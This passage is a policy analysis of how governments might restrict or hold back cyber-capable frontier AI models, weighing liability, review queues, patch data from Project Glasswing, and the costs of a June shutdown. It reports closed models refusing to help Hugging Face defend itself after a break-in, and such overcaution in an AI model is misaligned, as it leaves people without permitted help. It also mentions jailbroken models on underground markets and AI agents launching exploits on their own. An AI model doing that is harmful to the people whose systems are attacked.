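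The worst disasters would cost more than a company could pay. If a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion in damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of the total. Weil proposes charging developers extra in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse, and requiring insurance. Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital network and did little damage, but a court found a one in a thousand chance that the same failure would have caused a $1 trillion loss. The court could add $1 billion to the damages. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent near misses, but a judge or jury would have to estimate that chance, which is at least as hard as the judgement that critics don't trust officials to make.

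Rules on how people use models, which Andrew Ng preferred, do little against an anonymous attacker abroad. The developer might then be the only available defendant, and it could argue that the attacker was the real cause of the harm.

Governments can combine these approaches. Anthropic's framework says that following a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and the FRONTIER Act preserves state laws on how people and businesses use AI. Liability covers ordinary harms that an emergency power would not, and it gives developers a reason to withdraw a faulty model before anyone orders them to. Liability does little to deter a company like Moonshot AI, because an American victim who won a judgment might struggle to collect it in Beijing.

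## What a delay gains and what it costs

The FRONTIER Act could keep a model off the market for 135 days. During that time, officials would have other models to review, rival developers would be catching up, and defenders would be repairing software. Estimating how fast each group works gives a rough idea of what a hold is worth.

### How many reviews run at once

At the 2026 pace, developers would release about 20 flagship models in those 135 days. If officials took 30 days to review each one, they would have an average of about 4.4 reviews under way at once (20 ÷ 135 × 30). This calculation uses Little's law from queueing theory, which multiplies the arrival rate by the length of a review. The law holds even if models arrive unevenly, as long as officials keep up in the long run.

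Executive Order 14409 provides for at most 30 days of early government access. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, but that is an optimistic estimate of how long a review takes, because officials had already been familiar with the model for about a month. The number of models also depends on whether revised versions count. Epoch AI's table includes them, and at the rate it shows, about 35 models would arrive in 135 days.

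| Models arriving in 135 days | Reviews at once if each takes 13 days | Reviews at once if each takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flagships | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 35, with revised versions | 3.4 | 7.8 |

The review workload would be manageable but substantial. The EU's AI safety unit, which has about 40 people, could assign nine people to each of 4.4 reviews or five to each of 7.8 if its whole staff worked only on reviews.

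An agency also needs capacity for more than the average number of simultaneous reviews. If releases came at random, five or more reviews would be running at once almost half the time, and seven or more about 16% of the time. Four teams would fall steadily behind, because they could finish only 18 reviews a year while 20 models arrived. After a year, a new model would wait about 40 days for its review to begin.

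Officials can't count on low participation to keep the number of reviews down. Reddy (2026) argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers have strong incentives to take part, since the benchmark is classified and a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking. Screening models before review would reduce the workload much more. Only four models set a new overall record on Epoch's index between January and mid-August, so an agency that reviewed only those models, for 30 days each, would have had a review under way about half the time. But it would have missed models such as GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill rose sharply even though it set no overall record.

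### How long a hold protects

Holding back a dangerous model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. Suppose a free model with the same ability will appear in six months. A one-month hold then protects people for one month, and a permanent ban protects them for six. After that, the ban still deprives users of the model but no longer keeps the ability from attackers.

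Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so six months is within that range. The answer also depends on the assumptions that nobody gets around the hold, that attackers could use the closed model as soon as it was public, and that the hold doesn't affect when the free model arrives.

| Situation | A one-month hold buys | A permanent ban buys |
|---|---|---|
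| A comparable free model arrives after six months | One month | Six months |
| A rival sells a comparable model with weak safeguards after three months | One month | Three months |
| Someone steals the weights after two weeks and publishes them | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| The closed model's safeguards would have stopped attackers anyway | Nothing | Nothing |
| Open developers need the closed model's answers to catch up | One month | Possibly much more than six months |

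The fourth row shows why testing safeguards matters as much as testing ability. If the closed model's safeguards work, attackers have to wait for the free model whether or not the closed one is on sale, so a hold on the closed model only takes it away from honest users.

The last row reflects the worry about distillation. If open developers depend heavily on it, a hold delays them too. But a long ban could also help trailing developers catch up by sending them customers and money.

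### What trusted partners found and repaired

A month of protection is most useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Project Glasswing is the best test of this so far. By 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious.

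The clearest figure for repairs comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for repairs by all the partners, so most of the 10,000 are evidence only that flaws were found.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with its reports.

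In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. The number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

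By the autumn, that excuse largely no longer applied. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings in open-source software listed 37,966 possible flaws, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches, or about one patch for every eight reports (Anthropic, 2026). Restricted access achieved even less than these figures suggest, because the dashboard includes flaws that other Claude models found, and Fable 5 had been on general sale since the summer.

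Outside checks give further reason for caution. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger and found 421 patches on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

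A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic wrote in May that companies were releasing patched software faster, and noted that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic also warns on its dashboard that maintainers' patches may not be widely installed, and it has published no figures on how many users have them. The best evidence that restricted access helped is therefore a large number of fixes in a few well-staffed companies' products and a few hundred in open-source projects.

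### What attackers did meanwhile

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which was about the same as the rate for all flaws in the first half of the year. They had exploited one of the 126 Glasswing flaws that had public identifiers.

Published flaws of all kinds rose 45% from the previous half-year, while the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10%. But among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers had used almost a quarter of these flaws on or before the day of publication, too early for even a prompt update to prevent the first attacks.

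These figures don't show how much attackers used AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database based on published reports, lists 27 attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI carried out at least part of the attack with some independence, up from 13 in 2025. The rest include frauds with cloned voices, which have little to do with models like Mythos. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and both attention and reporting have grown.

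In November, Google's security researchers described a framework that exploited flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Software makers had already patched those flaws, so the victims needed faster updates more than the discovery of new bugs. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that both state-backed hackers and criminal groups are increasingly using such tools.

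Garrity concludes that the danger has been "real but modest" and that access to better models probably helps defenders more than attackers. However, his data stop at the end of June. Until then, almost nobody outside a vetted list could use a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The data therefore can't show whether the numbers are low because the danger was exaggerated or because holding the models back worked.

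### What the June shutdown cost

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best case for measuring the downsides of a restriction, because customers were already using both models. It also produced the largest organised protest. On Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, security and technology executives, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). By Tuesday nearly 150 people had signed the request (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026), including Schneier and a former AI officer of the NSA (Fortune, 2026).

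The executives argued that the order took the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they also argued, as Anthropic did, that other models could do the same security work. These arguments weaken each other, because defenders who could switch to another model lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Mythos 5 was harder to replace for the vetted defenders who used it.

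Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many of those defenders had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their methods, and that the shutdown cut this work short. Selected US organisations lost two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a count of the repairs the shutdown delayed, or of the attacks that timely repairs would have prevented.

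Ordinary customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, Fortune (2026) reported. But a company that had built Fable 5 into its products had to switch models at short notice. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might also need controls on every internal tool that sent requests to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee or contractor used it.

Lost revenue is harder to estimate. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus, gives no figure for June. The prospectus ties its warning of "material revenue losses" to the government's decision in February to stop using Claude, and links the June order to reputational harm.

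Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, all its products together would earn about $2.3 billion in the 18 days that the order lasted, which sets a rough ceiling on the revenue lost. The actual loss must have been a small part of this, because Fable 5 was three days old and the other models stayed on sale. Many subscribers were also not due to pay extra for Fable 5 until after 22 June, more than halfway through the shutdown.

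### What people expected it to cost

Most of the large costs that people attributed to the order were predictions. Some of these can now be checked.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared the forecasting company's estimates from before and after the order. The central forecast for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion a year, but the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public in November, slightly earlier than the forecast's midpoint.

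Axios reported a fear that developers would remove the skills defenders rely on from their models, to avoid being the next target. This partly happened for a while, when Fable 5 had a stricter classifier, but within months Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were giving defenders more freedom. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government doubted that developers would still want to cooperate with government testers. Developers have kept cooperating, though perhaps because they fear another order.

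The prediction with the highest stakes was that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers. Fortune (2026) suggested that they might move towards domestic models, which China has and Europe largely lacks. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that the EU pushed for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence and that India used the episode to speed up work on its own AI. These reactions don't show that customers left, but they are signs of distrust, which may matter more in the long term.

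Scientific American compares the order with US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, under which companies ended up with one set of products for home and another for abroad until the Clinton administration relaxed the rules. Swire, an expert the magazine interviewed, says the United States also harms its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure is poorly protected. For example, an American bank that relies on a European payment system benefits from repairs to that system.

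RANE, a risk analysis firm, predicted that the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives a similar warning in its prospectus, that tighter Western rules could let companies in less regulated places grow faster. Companies list possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects this to happen.

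The effect on competition with China depends on whether the government stops a model's release or its training. A ban on release costs the developer sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The ban also keeps the model's answers away from Chinese developers who might train on them. So a short ban on release could leave the technical lead over China unchanged or even widen it. Stopping the training of a new model shortens that lead by a day for each day of delay, if Chinese developers carry on.

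### Two ways to be wrong

Officials can mistakenly restrict a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one. How much harm either mistake does depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release.

In an invented example, holding back a harmless model for a month costs its users and developer $100 million, while a dangerous model lets attackers do $10 million of damage a day. A month of testing is enough to tell whether a model is harmless or dangerous.

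If a dangerous model is closed and its developer withdraws it ten days after release, it does $100 million of damage. Holding a safe model costs the same amount, so officials should hold a model only if they think it more likely than not to be dangerous. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can use the model until a comparable one would have been freely available anyway. If that takes six months, the damage is $1.8 billion, and officials should hold the model if the chance of danger is above about one in 19.

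This is the best argument for treating open-weight models more strictly before publication. It applies only to the few that are about to become the strongest open model in a dangerous field, because releasing any other model adds almost no damage.

The stakes are lower for closed models only if someone notices the misuse quickly. If that took 60 days instead of ten, the damage would be $600 million, and officials should act on a one in seven chance. Developers can at least watch how customers use a closed model. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* warns that this source of information will shrink as attackers stop using hosted models, and expects attackers to share less on public channels too. They can already buy jailbroken and custom models, as well as AI hacking services, on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

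Defenders also switch to other models when restrictions are too tight. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help it, according to ABI Research. In this case, the safeguards blocked the victim without affecting the attacker.

Withdrawing a model hardly helps against some dangers. If a user can design a pathogen with it in one afternoon, a recall the next day comes too late. The damage could also be so large that even a small chance of it would outweigh a month of lost sales. A government could reasonably be stricter with a closed model that is good at biology than with one that is good at hacking.

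Wrongly delaying a model is also harder to see than wrongly allowing one. Journalists can name a model that helped to shut down a hospital, and the official who allowed its release. But if a hospital is hacked because its software supplier had to wait for a better tool, probably nobody will know that the delay was the cause. Officials therefore have a personal reason to restrict too much, unless a law requires them to count the harm caused by delays.

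### Should defenders have to wait?

People who want fast releases can argue that the flaws already exist and that attackers will be able to find them within months whatever the government does. A hold denies the best tools for checking code to nearly all the organisations and individuals that Anthropic expected to need them, who are also the people who can repair their own code fastest. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product based on Opus 4.7, a model it already sold to the public, customers used the model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Those companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

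People who favour caution can reply that software flaws now take longer to repair than to find. Putting a stronger model on general sale would help attackers and defenders find flaws at the same time, but attackers need only one that works, while defenders have to check, patch and install a fix for every serious one. On this view, the most exposed software should be repaired first. Even OpenAI, which wants to sell its models widely, published a letter in August asking that defenders get cyber-capable AI, starting with the most essential services.

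The disagreement is partly about whether extra time leads to more repairs. Large companies such as Mozilla have shown that it can, but the evidence from open-source software is less encouraging. Anthropic's dashboard gained about 200 patches between early September and early November, roughly 100 a month, and almost 4,500 reported flaws were still unpatched. At that rate maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports, while open models catch up in four to seven months. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are minor or mistaken and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. But a hold of a month or two would not come close to clearing it unless someone also paid for more people to check reports and write patches.
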